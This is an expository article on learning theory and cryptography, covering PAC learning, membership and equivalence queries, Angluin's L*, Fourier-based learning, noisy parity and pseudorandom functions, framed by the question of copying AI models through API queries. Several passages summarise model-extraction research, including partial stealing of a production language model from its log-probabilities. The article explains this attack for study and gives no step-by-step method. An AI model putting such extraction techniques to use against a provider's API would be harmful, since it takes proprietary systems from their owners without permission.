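# What query access reveals about a function: learning theory, obfuscation and the copying of AI models

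## What it means to learn a function by asking it questions

A function is a rule that assigns an output to every possible input, and a program is one way of computing it. A program's owner can let other people use it without giving them a copy. Users send inputs, and the owner's machine runs the program and returns the outputs. Researchers call this query access, or oracle access. Companies offer most commercial AI models this way, through an application programming interface (API). Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that OpenAI did not disclose the size or architecture of GPT-4, although customers could query it.

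Learning theorists have found procedures that rebuild some functions from their outputs, and cryptographers have found functions that no such procedure can rebuild. So whether someone can sell a function's answers without giving the function away must depend on what the buyer may ask, how good a copy has to be, and what kind of function it is.

The functions that companies most want to protect are neural networks. A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable coefficients called weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed non-linear step. A common one is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces the desired outputs on a large set of examples. A language model is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces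 of words. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. Distillation trains one network, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher.

### Kinds of access

A learner with the weakest kind of access gets only random examples. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) describes the source of these examples as an oracle that takes no input. Each call returns a pair (x, f(x)), with x drawn from a probability distribution D that the learner does not know. Someone reading a stranger's old exchanges with a chatbot is in roughly this position.

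In a membership query, the learner picks an input x and gets back a yes or a no. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) gives the example of poker, where each query names two particular hands and the answer is whether the first beats the second. Choosing the input can help a great deal. Suppose a function takes 1,000 bits but its output depends on only 10 of them, and the learner does not know which 10. If the random examples can come from any distribution D, Servedio knows of no method using them that beats trying out groups of 10 bits, and there are more than 10^23 such groups. A learner with queries can start from two inputs that give different outputs and query a third, made by changing half of the bits where the first differs from the second to match the second. The third input's output must differ from that of one of the first two, and those two inputs differ in only about half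 as many bits as the original pair. Repeating this about ten times isolates one bit that matters.

A value query returns an exact real number instead of a label. Suppose the hidden function is f(x) = wx, with an unknown w between 0 and 1. One value query at x = 1 gives w. If the learner is told only whether the output exceeds one half, it has to vary x and find w by bisection, which takes about ten queries for three decimal places. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) use bisection in this way when they replace value queries with labels, which requires somewhat stronger assumptions.

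For language models, the natural counterpart is the logit query. The learner submits any sequence of tokens and receives the scores of all possible next tokens, so a single answer can contain 100,000 numbers. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) define their oracle as returning the logarithms of the next-token probabilities, which differ from the logits only by a constant added to every score. They present this as a format that many APIs support, but Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model in 2024 whose API returned the complete list. APIs usually returned the log-probabilities of only the few most likely tokens, and an attacker had to reconstruct the rest.

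Finally, the outsider may hold the program itself, and can then run it on any input, which replaces every kind of query, and also look inside. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) studies this case under the name PAC-distillation, a wider use of "distillation" than the usual one, since the copier reads the teacher's weights. One task in the paper is to take a network that in effect computes a decision tree, a nest of yes-or-no tests on single input bits, and write out the tree explicitly. For d input bits and a tree with s leaves, the best guarantee from random examples needs time that grows like d raised to a multiple of log s. When inputs are uniformly random, queries reduce this time to about d² times s raised to a multiple of log log s. Boix-Adserà's own algorithm reads the network's internal values and needs time that grows only as a fixed power of the quantities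 involved. Some of that gain comes from assuming that the internal values encode the steps of the tree in a simple linear way. The problem of obfuscation is whether a programmer could scramble a program so thoroughly that holding it gives no advantage over querying it.

### What a copier may want

"Stealing a model" can mean different things. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sorts the possible aims by how closely the copy must match the original.

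The most demanding aim is to recover the exact weights, which is impossible for ReLU networks from outputs alone. For example, if a neuron computes max(0, 2x) and the next layer multiplies the result by 3, changing the 2 to 4 and the 3 to 1.5 gives the same result for every x. Reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, also leaves the function unchanged. No number of queries can distinguish these networks, because they all give the same output for every input. Researchers therefore use "parameter recovery" to mean recovering the weights up to changes of this kind.

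A copier might settle for a program that gives the same output as the original on every input, even if it works differently inside. Jagielski and colleagues call this functionally equivalent extraction. They prove that deciding whether two neural networks compute the same function is NP-hard, even for someone holding both sets of weights. Unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists expect, no efficient method can decide this for every pair of networks, so a copier may be unable to tell whether a copy meets this strict standard.

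A less strict standard is that the copy matches the original on most typical inputs. Defining "typical" requires choosing a probability distribution over inputs. The copier's score is then the share of inputs drawn from that distribution on which the copy and the original agree, including inputs the original gets wrong. The extraction literature calls this share fidelity.

The copier may instead want only the teacher's useful abilities, without its mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues call this aim task accuracy and rank it as the easiest. It can conflict with fidelity. If a teacher answers 90% of exam questions correctly, a student that gets every question right agrees with the teacher on only 90% of them, while a student with perfect fidelity scores only 90% on the exam. Even having the original training data does not guarantee fidelity. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*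 (2024) cites an experiment in which the copier had that data and all the training settings, and the best copy still disagreed with the original on about one input in fifteen.

A result about one aim therefore doesn't always apply to another. Recovering the parameters yields identical outputs, and identical outputs yield perfect agreement on any distribution. It follows that if no feasible procedure can even approximate a function, none can copy it exactly. But a proof that exact copying takes too many queries leaves open whether a few would suffice for a good approximation. And even if a teacher's outputs are provably hard to imitate, a student may pick up the same abilities from other data. A company worried about a rival product has most reason to fear the copying of its model's abilities, and impossibility proofs for exact copying are least informative about that aim.

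### Efficiency, and why theorems concern classes

Theorists define learnability for a class of functions because any single function is trivially learnable. Some program computes it, and a "learner" that prints this program succeeds without asking anything. With a class, the learner doesn't know which member it has been given, only the class, and it must succeed on every member. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, set the pattern by requiring a single procedure that works for all programs in a class and runs in a feasible number of steps.

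A procedure is feasible, or efficient, if its running time and number of queries grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem. For 100 input bits, a cubic procedure takes about a million steps, while one that tries every input takes 2^100, or about 1.27 × 10^30.

The standard that grew out of Valiant's paper is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learner sees random examples from D and outputs a hypothesis h. With probability at least 1 − δ over the luck of the draw, h must satisfy

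Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε, for x drawn from D.

The guarantee must hold for every distribution D and for any error ε and failure probability δ above zero. The learner needs to be allowed some error because it cannot rule out rare exceptions without seeing nearly everything, and some chance of failure because it may always draw an unrepresentative sample.

Surprisingly few examples suffice. Suppose the class contains N functions and the learner outputs any member that fits all m examples. A member with error above ε fits them all with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are no more than N such bad members, so the chance that any of them survives is at most N·e^(−εm). This falls to δ once

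m = (1/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ)).

For a class of 2^100 functions, with ε and δ both at 1%, that comes to about 7,400 examples.

The difficulty is finding a member that fits. Searching through 2^100 candidates is infeasible, and for many classes nobody knows a shortcut. Servedio stresses that a modest number of examples can contain everything needed to identify a function even when no efficient procedure can extract it. Valiant had already argued that if good ciphers exist, some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn, even when the learner chooses the inputs. Pseudorandom functions, which no feasible process with query access can tell from random ones, make that argument precise.

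### A parity and a password

Two small classes of functions show how much the answers can differ. Each class contains 2^100 functions that map 100 bits to a single bit.

A parity function on 100-bit inputs has a secret set of positions, say 3, 17 and 58, and outputs 1 when an odd number of the bits in those positions are 1. A learner can find the set by querying, for each position, the input with a 1 there and zeros elsewhere. The answer is 1 exactly when the position is in the set. After 100 queries the learner knows the whole set and can write a program that is correct on all 2^100 inputs. No strategy can guarantee success with fewer queries, because there are 2^100 possible sets and, in the worst case, each answer rules out at most half of those remaining. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (Bshouty, 2017) treats the variant in which the function may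 also flip all its outputs. This variant requires one more query, on the all-zero input, and the same counting argument shows that 101 is the minimum.

The learner has little need to choose its questions when the function is a parity. Each random example gives a linear equation, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, about which positions are in the set. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, solves the system efficiently. If the inputs are uniformly random, 110 examples determine the set with probability above 99.9%. All of this requires every answer to be correct.

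A password function outputs 1 on one secret input and 0 everywhere else. To argue that exact learning is hopeless here, Angluin imagines an opponent who has not yet settled on a password and answers "no" to every query. Each "no" eliminates one string, and as long as two remain, the learner cannot know which is the secret. In the worst case, learning a 100-bit password therefore takes 2^100 − 1 queries, or about 40 trillion years at a billion queries a second.

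Yet anyone can write an almost perfect copy of the password function without asking any questions, because a program that always outputs 0 is wrong on only one input in 2^100. As a copy of a parity, the same program would be wrong on half of all inputs, unless the secret set is empty.

How accurate the constant 0 is depends on D. If customers log in with the password, typical inputs include it, and the constant 0 is wrong on the only inputs that matter. But then random examples will soon include the password too. Angluin's PAC learner draws a sample, outputs the password if it appears, and otherwise guesses any string that has not appeared. The number of examples it needs grows only linearly with the length of the password. Random examples can thus show a learner which inputs are likely under D, which membership queries cannot do, so the order from weak to strong access is not perfectly strict.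 Bhattamishra and colleagues note that several elementary classes, including this one, cannot be learned efficiently from queries alone.

Someone who has a program with the password written into it needs no queries, but having the program for a parity function saves only 100 queries.

Some neural networks are as hard to learn from queries as a password is to guess. Jagielski and colleagues construct two-layer networks, 3k neurons wide, that output zero except on a tiny region of the inputs, at most one part in p^k, where p is the number of values each input can take. Finding that region takes on the order of p^k queries in the worst case, even if each answer includes the logits. For 8-bit image pixels p is 256, so copying a network only 30 neurons wide exactly can take about 10^24 queries. Any efficient method for exact copying therefore depends on the assumption that the network is not one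 of these.

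## Functions that can be learned from queries

A password is hard to find because every wrong guess gets the same answer. Many other classes of functions give more informative answers, and for several of these classes, known algorithms can efficiently reconstruct any member. Parities are the simplest example, and finite automata are a much richer one.

A finite automaton reads a string one letter at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The current state and the next letter determine the next state. The automaton accepts the string if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. For example, an automaton with two states can check whether a string of a's and b's contains an even number of a's. It switches state at every a and stays in the same state at every b.

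### Reconstructing an automaton

Angluin's *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987) gives an algorithm, L*, for learning a finite automaton. The learner knows the alphabet but not the number of states, and a membership query reveals only whether the automaton accepts a given string. The learner must therefore infer from the answers whether two strings lead to the same state. If they do, adding the same ending to both always gives the same answer, so a single ending that gives different answers proves that the states differ.

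*Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* (Fisman, 2018) describes an infinite grid with a row for every possible beginning of a string, a column for every possible ending, and in each cell the answer for the combined string. For a regular language, the Myhill–Nerode theorem shows that this grid has only finitely many different rows, one for each state of the smallest automaton that gives the right answers. L* fills in a small part of the grid, called the observation table, until it can tell all the different rows apart.

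The table has a set S of beginnings and a set E of endings. It also has a row for every string that extends a member of S by one letter. The course note *Learning Automata* (2024) gives Angluin's procedure in pseudocode. The learner fills the cells with membership queries and then checks two conditions:

- The table is closed if every one-letter extension has the same row as some member of S. If an extension has a new row, it leads to a state that S does not yet represent, so the learner adds it to S.
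- The table is consistent if any two members of S with the same row still have the same row as each other after the same letter x is added to both. If the extended strings differ on some ending e, the original two cannot lead to the same state. The learner adds the ending xe to E, which separates them.

Suppose the target automaton accepts strings of a's and b's that contain an even number of a's. The learner starts with only the empty string in S and in E. The automaton accepts the empty string, since zero is even, rejects a, and accepts b. The row for a differs from the row for every string in S, so the table is not closed. The learner moves a into S and queries its two extensions, aa and ab.

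| Beginning | In S? | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| empty string | yes | yes |
| a | yes | no |
| b | no | yes |
| aa | no | yes |
| ab | no | no |

The table is now closed, and it is consistent because no two members of S share a row. Each distinct row becomes a state, and the automaton starts in the state of the empty string, which is accepting. The row for a shows that the letter a leads from the start state to the other state, and the row for b shows that b keeps the automaton in the start state. From the other state, a leads back to the start and b changes nothing. This is the right automaton, and building it took five membership queries.

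The learner still cannot know that it is right. Angluin therefore added the equivalence query, in which the learner submits a complete hypothesis. The reply is either "yes" or a counterexample, a string on which the hypothesis and the target disagree.

This run needed no counterexample, but a slightly harder target does. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* use strings in which the number of b's leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The empty string, a and b all get the answer "no", so the learner's first hypothesis is an automaton that rejects everything. Suppose the counterexample is bbb. Angluin's learner adds it and all its prefixes to S. Now b and bb have the same row, but adding another b to each gives bb, which the target rejects, and bbb, which it accepts. The learner adds the ending b. The empty string and b still look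 alike, and the same check leads it to add the ending bb. That separates all four states:

| Beginning | Nothing added | b added | bb added |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty string | no | no | no |
| b | no | no | yes |
| bb | no | yes | no |
| bbb | yes | no | no |

The lecture notes use a later variant that gets more information from each counterexample. The learner runs the first i letters of the counterexample through its hypothesis, replaces them with the string that stands for the state reached, and queries the result with the remaining letters attached. The query returns the true answer when i is 0, because the string is unchanged, and the hypothesis's wrong answer when i is the full length. Binary search finds a point in between where the answer changes. At that point the hypothesis has merged two states that the remaining letters tell apart.

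For a target with m states, an alphabet of k letters and counterexamples of length at most n, this variant needs at most m equivalence queries and about m²(k + 1) + m log n membership queries. With 100 states, two letters and counterexamples of up to 1,000 letters, that is about 31,000 membership queries.

### Doing without equivalence queries

A company that sells answers has no reason to check customers' copies for them, but random testing can mostly replace that check. The learner draws inputs from the distribution D it cares about, obtains the correct outputs, and compares them with its hypothesis. Any disagreement is a counterexample. As Servedio notes, on the order of log(1/δ)/ε tests will expose a hypothesis with error above ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If L* needs as many as 100 rounds and the learner wants 99% accuracy with 99% confidence overall, about 920 tests per round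 are enough.

The learner then gets a PAC guarantee instead of an exact copy. If it can generate typical inputs itself, it needs only ordinary query access. Engineers already use L* this way on systems whose code they cannot read. Fisman's list of applications includes bank card protocols, smart card readers, botnet protocols and legacy software.

Random tests can miss counterexamples, though. Consider a combination lock, an automaton that accepts exactly one string of 100 bits. It needs only 102 states: one for each number of correct digits so far, from 0 to 100, and one for failure. With membership queries alone, the learner has to guess the combination, as it would a password. An equivalence query on "reject everything" reveals the combination immediately, because it is the only counterexample. But if the learner replaces the equivalence query with tests on uniformly random strings, it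 will almost certainly miss the combination, and L* will stop with a one-state automaton that rejects everything.

This hardly matters under that distribution for a lock that opens on a single string. But the automaton might do something much more elaborate after the right combination, and the learner would miss all of it. Random testing gives a guarantee only about behaviour that the test inputs reach.

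Equivalence queries alone are not enough either. Fisman cites Angluin's proofs that no polynomial-time algorithm learns automata from only one of the two kinds of query, although the proof for equivalence queries assumes that the teacher may choose any counterexample. A learner may instead have only a fixed collection of labelled strings. Gold proved that deciding whether some automaton with a given number of states fits such a collection is NP-complete.

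Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav applied L* to neural networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018). Like an automaton, a recurrent network reads a string one letter at a time, but its state is a long list of real numbers. The researchers answered membership queries by running the network. To answer equivalence queries, they divided the network's possible internal states into a few regions, which gave a crude automaton, and compared this with L*'s hypothesis. When the two disagreed on a string, the researchers ran the network to see which was wrong. If it was the hypothesis, they gave L* the string as a counterexample. If it was the crude automaton, they divided the regions more finely.

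The method recovered small automata that matched networks trained on standard test languages. It also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. For example, it found short strings misclassified by a network that had been trained to recognise simplified email addresses and had made no mistakes on its test set. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, a 2019 sequel by the same researchers, removed the need to look inside the network. It compared the probabilities a language model gave to possible next tokens, and treated two beginnings of a string as the same state if these probabilities were close enough. The result was a probabilistic automaton that approximated the model.

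L* needs more queries and computation as the number of states grows, which limits the networks it can learn. A network that tracks 100 independent yes-or-no facts about its input corresponds to an automaton with 2^100 states.

### Finding the parities inside a function

Other algorithms avoid states altogether and approximate a function by a combination of parities. The algebra is easier if the bit 0 becomes +1 and the bit 1 becomes −1. The parity over a set S of positions is then the product of the inputs in those positions, written χ_S(x). Every function f from n bits to ±1 is a weighted sum of parities in exactly one way:

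f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) χ_S(x), where f̂(S) = E[f(x) χ_S(x)].

E is the average over uniformly random inputs, and the weights f̂(S) are the Fourier coefficients of f. Each coefficient is the share of inputs on which f agrees with the corresponding parity, minus the share on which it disagrees. It is 1 if f is that parity, and 0 if they agree on half the inputs.

Take the function "if bit 1 is 0, output bit 2; otherwise output bit 3". Its expansion is

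f(x) = ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₃.

Four coefficients have size ½ and all the others are zero, even if the input has another 97 bits that f ignores.

The squares of the coefficients always add up to 1, so at most 1/θ² of them can have size θ or more. For example, no function has more than 100 coefficients of size at least 0.1. The learner can estimate any one coefficient from random examples alone, by averaging f(x)χ_S(x) over them. The difficulty is finding which of the 2^n sets S have large coefficients.

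Goldreich and Levin found a way to search for the large coefficients in a cryptographic setting, and Kushilevitz and Mansour turned it into a learning algorithm. The learner groups the sets S by which of the first r positions they contain. The weight of a group is the sum of the squared coefficients in it. The learner starts with one group, of weight 1. At each step it splits every group in two, according to whether the sets contain the next position, and discards any group whose weight is below θ². It therefore always keeps a group that contains a coefficient of size at least θ. Since the weights add up to at most 1, it keeps at most 1/θ² groups at each step. With exact weights, n = 100 and θ = 0.1, the learner examines at most 20,000 groups instead of 2^100 sets, and estimation errors increase this number only by a constant factor.

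In the example, the first split separates {2} and {3} from {1,2} and {1,3}, and each half has weight ½. After the split on the third position, each of the four sets has its own group of weight ¼. From then on, the learner discards every group whose sets contain an irrelevant position, because that group has weight zero.

The remaining problem is to estimate the weight of a group that may contain 2^99 sets. For the group whose sets contain exactly the positions T among the first r, the weight equals

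E[f(y, z) f(y′, z) χ_T(y) χ_T(y′)],

where y and y′ are independent random choices of the first r bits and z is a random choice of the rest. The learner estimates this average by querying many pairs of inputs that share the same z. This is where it has to choose its inputs. At the first split of a 100-bit function, the two inputs in a pair must match in 99 bits, and a learner with random examples would have to wait for about 10^15 of them to see a single such pair.

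This method learns decision trees efficiently. For a leaf reached after d tests, the function that is 1 on the inputs arriving there and 0 elsewhere is a combination of 2^d parities, each with a coefficient of size 2^(−d). These sizes add up to 1 for each leaf, so for a tree with s leaves they add up to at most s. If the learner ignores every coefficient smaller than θ, the squares of the ignored coefficients add up to at most θs, which equals ε when θ = ε/s. The learner then outputs the sign of the sum of the remaining terms, which is wrong on at most a fraction ε of uniformly random inputs, apart from estimation errors. The running time is polynomial in n, s and 1/ε.

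Servedio describes an algorithm by Gopalan, Kalai and Klivans that works even when the target is not exactly a tree. It uses queries and uniformly random inputs to get within ε of the error of the best tree with s leaves. This setting is closer to copying a trained model, where one can hope at most that a simple description nearly fits. Golowich and colleagues derive a weak form of the Kushilevitz–Mansour result from their theorem about language models of low logit rank.

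### DNF formulas

A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of terms, each of which is an AND of input bits or their negations. "Bits 1 and 4 are on, or bit 7 is on and bit 9 is off" is a DNF formula with two terms. Every decision tree with s leaves can be written as a DNF formula with at most s terms, but some short DNF formulas can only be written as very large trees.

If the formula has no negations, Angluin's method, adapted from one of Valiant's, identifies it exactly using equivalence and membership queries. The learner starts with a hypothesis that always outputs 0 and receives a counterexample on which the target outputs 1. It turns off the counterexample's 1 bits one at a time, keeping each change only if a membership query shows that the target still outputs 1. The bits still on at the end are exactly the bits of one term. The learner adds this term to the hypothesis and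 asks for another counterexample. Each round uses at most n membership queries and finds a new term.

With negations, turning a bit off can make a term true as well as false, so this descent no longer works. Jackson proved in 1997 that general DNF formulas are still efficiently learnable with queries, provided accuracy is measured on uniformly random inputs. The proof starts from the fact that, for every DNF formula, some parity predicts the output a little better than chance. If the formula outputs 1 about half the time, at least one of its s terms is true in at least 1/s of those cases, and that term is never true when the formula outputs 0. A term is a combination of parities, so one of these parities agrees with the formula noticeably more than half the time. If the formula strongly favours one output, a constant guess does better than chance.

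Jackson's algorithm finds such a parity with the Kushilevitz–Mansour search. It then gives more weight to the inputs that the parity gets wrong, searches again, and eventually combines the parities by a vote. This technique, called boosting, turns many weak predictors into an accurate one. The running time is polynomial in n, in the number of terms and in 1/ε.

The survey *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026) reports that Feldman extended the result to distributions in which the input bits are independent but not necessarily balanced. It also reports that the only efficient classical algorithms for learning DNF under the uniform distribution still need membership queries.

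### Parity with noise

Learning a parity from noisy labels is the clearest example of how choosing the inputs can help a learner. In the standard noise model, each example has a uniformly random n-bit input, and its label is the parity of the input bits at a secret set of positions. Noise flips each label independently with probability η < 1/2.

Gaussian elimination solves the noiseless problem by adding equations together, but with noisy labels this also adds up their errors. If each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the sum of t equations is correct with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2η)^t. Isolating one bit of a 100-bit secret typically takes a sum of about 50 equations. If 10% of the labels are wrong, such a sum is correct with probability 50.0007%.

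Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found a way to add fewer equations, which Kothari, Lin and Manohar (2026) describe in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*. The learner divides the n positions into about ½ log n blocks. It groups the examples whose inputs match on the last block, then adds one example from each group to the others in that group, which cancels the block. It repeats this with the next block, and so on until one position is left. Each final equation is the sum of at most about √n of the originals. A sum of 10 equations with 10% noise is right about 55% of the time, and a majority vote over many such sums can determine the bit. But finding enough inputs that match on whole blocks takes 2^O(n/log n) examples, which is barely better than exponential.

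The problem is easy with queries if the noise in each answer is independent. The learner makes the same n queries as for a noiseless parity, repeats each one, and takes the majority answer. With 10% noise and 100 positions, repeating each query 29 times, for 2,900 queries in all, brings the chance of any mistake below 1%. The number of repetitions grows like 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the noise rate, so it stays polynomial unless the noise is extremely close to one half.

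Repeating a query doesn't help if the function always gives the same wrong answer to the same input, as an imperfect program would. The learner can instead query random inputs in pairs that differ only in position i. The two correct outputs differ exactly when i is in the secret set. If the errors fall at random on 10% of inputs, 82% of the pairs correctly show whether i is in the set. Even if an adversary places the errors, the majority of pairs are still right as long as fewer than a quarter of inputs are affected. With more errors than that, several parities may fit about equally well, but the Goldreich–Levin search still returns a short list containing the right one. At 40% errors, for instance, the secret parity has a coefficient of 0.2, and at most 25 parities can have a coefficient that large. Goldreich and Levin wanted such a search to recover a secret from a program that predicts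 its parities only slightly better than chance.

These functions are easy to learn with queries but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to learn from random examples. Golowich and colleagues give their learner queries instead of samples because even the simplest language models they study can encode noisy parities. This gap in difficulty also allows covert learning, in which a learner disguises the queries that matter to it.

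Nobody has proved that noisy parity is hard. The belief that it is rests on decades of failed attempts to solve it efficiently, and work from 2026 has not overturned it. According to Kothari and colleagues, the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm and a 2005 variant, which needs far fewer examples but more time, are still the best after more than 20 years. Their own algorithm takes about the same time to solve a related problem, certifying that no parity fits a set of random labels much better than chance. They also show that a powerful family of optimisation methods, the sum-of-squares hierarchy, cannot match this algorithm. Researchers often take lower bounds for those methods as evidence that a problem is hard, so this result makes such evidence unreliable here.

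In the sparse version of the problem, each example involves only k of the n positions. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) makes some progress on this version when the noise shrinks as n grows. For k = 4 and a noise rate of n^(−0.8), it lowers the number of examples an efficient test needs from just over n^1.6 to just over n^1.4. The test only distinguishes noisy parities from random labels, but with up to n times as many examples the learner can also find the secret. For a wide range of noise rates and sample sizes, nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm exists.

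### Juntas, trees and DNF without queries

A k-junta is a function that depends on only k of its n input bits, like the earlier example on 1,000 bits. With queries, a learner can find these bits using the halving trick and then tabulate the function, all in time polynomial in n and 2^k, which is efficient when k is about log n. With random examples from an arbitrary distribution, the best known method is still essentially to try all sets of k bits, which takes time n^O(k). For uniformly random inputs, the fastest known algorithm takes time roughly n^(0.6k), according to Servedio.

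A paper from November 2026 makes it much less likely that an algorithm will close this gap for arbitrary distributions. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) relates the problem to learning with errors (LWE), the basis of much of modern cryptography. LWE resembles noisy parity, but the arithmetic is modulo a larger number and each equation is off by a small random amount. Vardi assumes that LWE takes nearly exponential time to solve, which is stronger than the usual assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm solves it. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn juntas on log n bits, or decision trees with n leaves, from random examples under every distribution, even if it may output any program as its hypothesis. Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson reached a similar conclusion in 2010, but from less familiar assumptions.

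Under the further assumption that LWE takes fully exponential time, Vardi rules out algorithms that run in time n^o(log n/(log log n)²). This lower bound is close to the running time of the best known algorithms, n^O(log n).

Algorithms with queries learn both juntas and decision trees in polynomial time under the same demanding standard, accuracy on any distribution. If Vardi's assumption is correct, queries therefore have an advantage over random examples for both classes that better algorithms for random examples could not remove. Short DNF formulas can express these juntas, so the result also implies that general DNF formulas are hard to learn from random examples. It leaves open the easier case of uniformly random inputs.

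Foroughmand-Araabi and Goliaei (2026), in *Non-Evolvability of Monotone DNF under the Uniform Distribution*, study that case for DNF formulas without negations. Their learner makes statistical queries, which return approximate averages over labelled examples, such as how often bit 3 is on when the output is 1, rather than the examples themselves. They prove, without any hardness assumption, that no such learner can efficiently reach 99% accuracy on all these formulas, even with unlimited computing time between queries. Most known algorithms for learning from random examples need only such averages, though Gaussian elimination is a well-known exception. An efficient algorithm for learning these formulas from ordinary random examples may still exist, but it would have to use the examples in a way that averages cannot capture. With membership queries, the method of turning bits off one at a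 time works.

Queries have not made every class easy to learn. When a copy of a DNF formula with negations and k terms must be accurate on an arbitrary distribution, the best algorithms Servedio reports take time polynomial in n and 2^k even with membership queries, which is practical for 10 terms but not for 100.

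## Functions that stay hidden from any feasible number of queries

A learner can reconstruct parities, automata and decision trees because each answer limits what the other answers can be. The answers of a truly random function are independent of one another. One way to define such a function is to flip a fair coin for each of the 2^128 possible 128-bit inputs and record the results in a table. After a million queries, the answer for any new input is still a coin flip. That table would be too large to store, but cryptographers can write short programs whose answers, under widely held assumptions, no efficient procedure can tell from coin flips.

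### Pseudorandom functions

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali introduced pseudorandom functions in 1984. A family of them has one function F_k for every n-bit key k, and anyone who knows k can compute F_k(x) quickly. The definition involves a tester with query access to a box. The box contains either F_k, for a key chosen at random, or a truly random function R. The tester knows how the family works but not the key, and it outputs 1 if it thinks the box is keyed. The family is pseudorandom if, for every efficient tester T, the gap

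|Pr[T outputs 1 when given F_k] − Pr[T outputs 1 when given R]|

is negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/n^c for every constant c as n grows.

Their construction starts from a simpler object, a pseudorandom generator G. It stretches a random n-bit seed into 2n bits that no efficient test can tell from 2n random bits. Write G₀(s) for the left half of the output on seed s and G₁(s) for the right half. To evaluate the function, the owner starts with the key and reads the input one bit at a time, keeping the left half after a 0 and the right half after a 1. On the three-bit input 101, this gives:

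| Input read so far | Value the owner holds |
|---|---|
| nothing | k |
| 1 | G₁(k) |
| 10 | G₀(G₁(k)) |
| 101 | G₁(G₀(G₁(k))) |

The last value is the output. The eight possible inputs lead to the eight leaves of a binary tree with the key at its root. The inputs 100 and 101 share a path until the last step, so their outputs are the two halves of G applied to the same secret value. These outputs still seem unrelated because the two halves of G's output look like independent random strings. With 128-bit inputs the tree has 2^128 leaves, but each answer takes only 128 applications of G.

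The security proof replaces the tree's values with random ones, one level at a time. First, two truly random strings replace the halves of G(k) below the root. A tester that could detect this change could also tell G's output from random bits, which is impossible by assumption. Four random strings then replace the values on the second level, and eight replace those on the third, which makes the function truly random. A tester that can tell the original tree from the final one must detect at least one of these replacements. In a large tree, a tester that makes q queries visits at most q places on each level, so the proof needs random strings only at those places. If no efficient test has an advantage above ε in telling a single output of G from random bits, then no efficient tester has an advantage above about nqε in telling the function from a truly random one.

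Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby later showed how to build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function, which is a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Pseudorandom functions therefore exist if one-way functions do.

### Why no learner beats guessing

Suppose the function returns only the first bit of its leaf. Suppose also that some efficient learner, after making any queries it likes, predicts the answer to a random new query with probability ½ + γ. Anyone could use this learner to build a tester:

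1. Let the learner query the unknown box until it outputs a hypothesis h.
2. Choose a random input x that the learner did not query, and query the box on x.
3. Output 1 if h(x) matches the box's answer, and 0 otherwise.

If the box is truly random, its answer on x is a coin flip independent of everything the learner saw, so h(x) matches it with probability exactly ½. If the box is keyed, they match with probability ½ + γ. The tester's gap is therefore γ, which must be negligible by definition, so no efficient learner can do noticeably better than guessing.

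Theorists call a learner weak if it only has to beat guessing by a small but noticeable margin. The proof rules out even weak learners, and the hypothesis h can take any form, such as a formula, an automaton or a large neural network, as long as it runs efficiently. A pseudorandom function has no easy approximation, unlike the password function, which a constant 0 matches almost perfectly.

A learner can memorise the answers it receives. After 2^40 queries, about a trillion, it has stored the answers for one in 2^88 of all 128-bit inputs. If customers only ask about the same thousand inputs, a table of those thousand answers is a perfect copy for their purposes. The theorem applies when inputs are so varied that new ones almost never repeat earlier ones.

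### The answers determine the key

After 148 queries, the answers almost certainly contain enough information to identify a 128-bit key. A wrong key gives the right one-bit answer about half the time, so the expected number of wrong keys that fit all 148 answers is 2^128/2^148, or about one millionth. But finding the key by checking all 2^128 possibilities at a billion billion a second would take about 11 trillion years.

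With unlimited computing power, a learner could succeed even without choosing its inputs. It could use the halving algorithm, which predicts each answer by a majority vote among all keys that fit the answers so far. Whenever the vote is wrong, the learner discards the keys that gave the wrong answer, which are at least half of those remaining. It can therefore make at most 128 mistakes before only the right key remains. But each prediction requires a vote among up to 2^128 keys.

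The obstacle would disappear if the learner had an NP oracle, an imaginary device that instantly answers any yes-or-no question for which a "yes" has a short, easily checked proof. The learner could ask whether any key that starts with 0 fits the 148 answers, then find the second bit the same way, and so on. After 128 questions, the learner would have the whole key.

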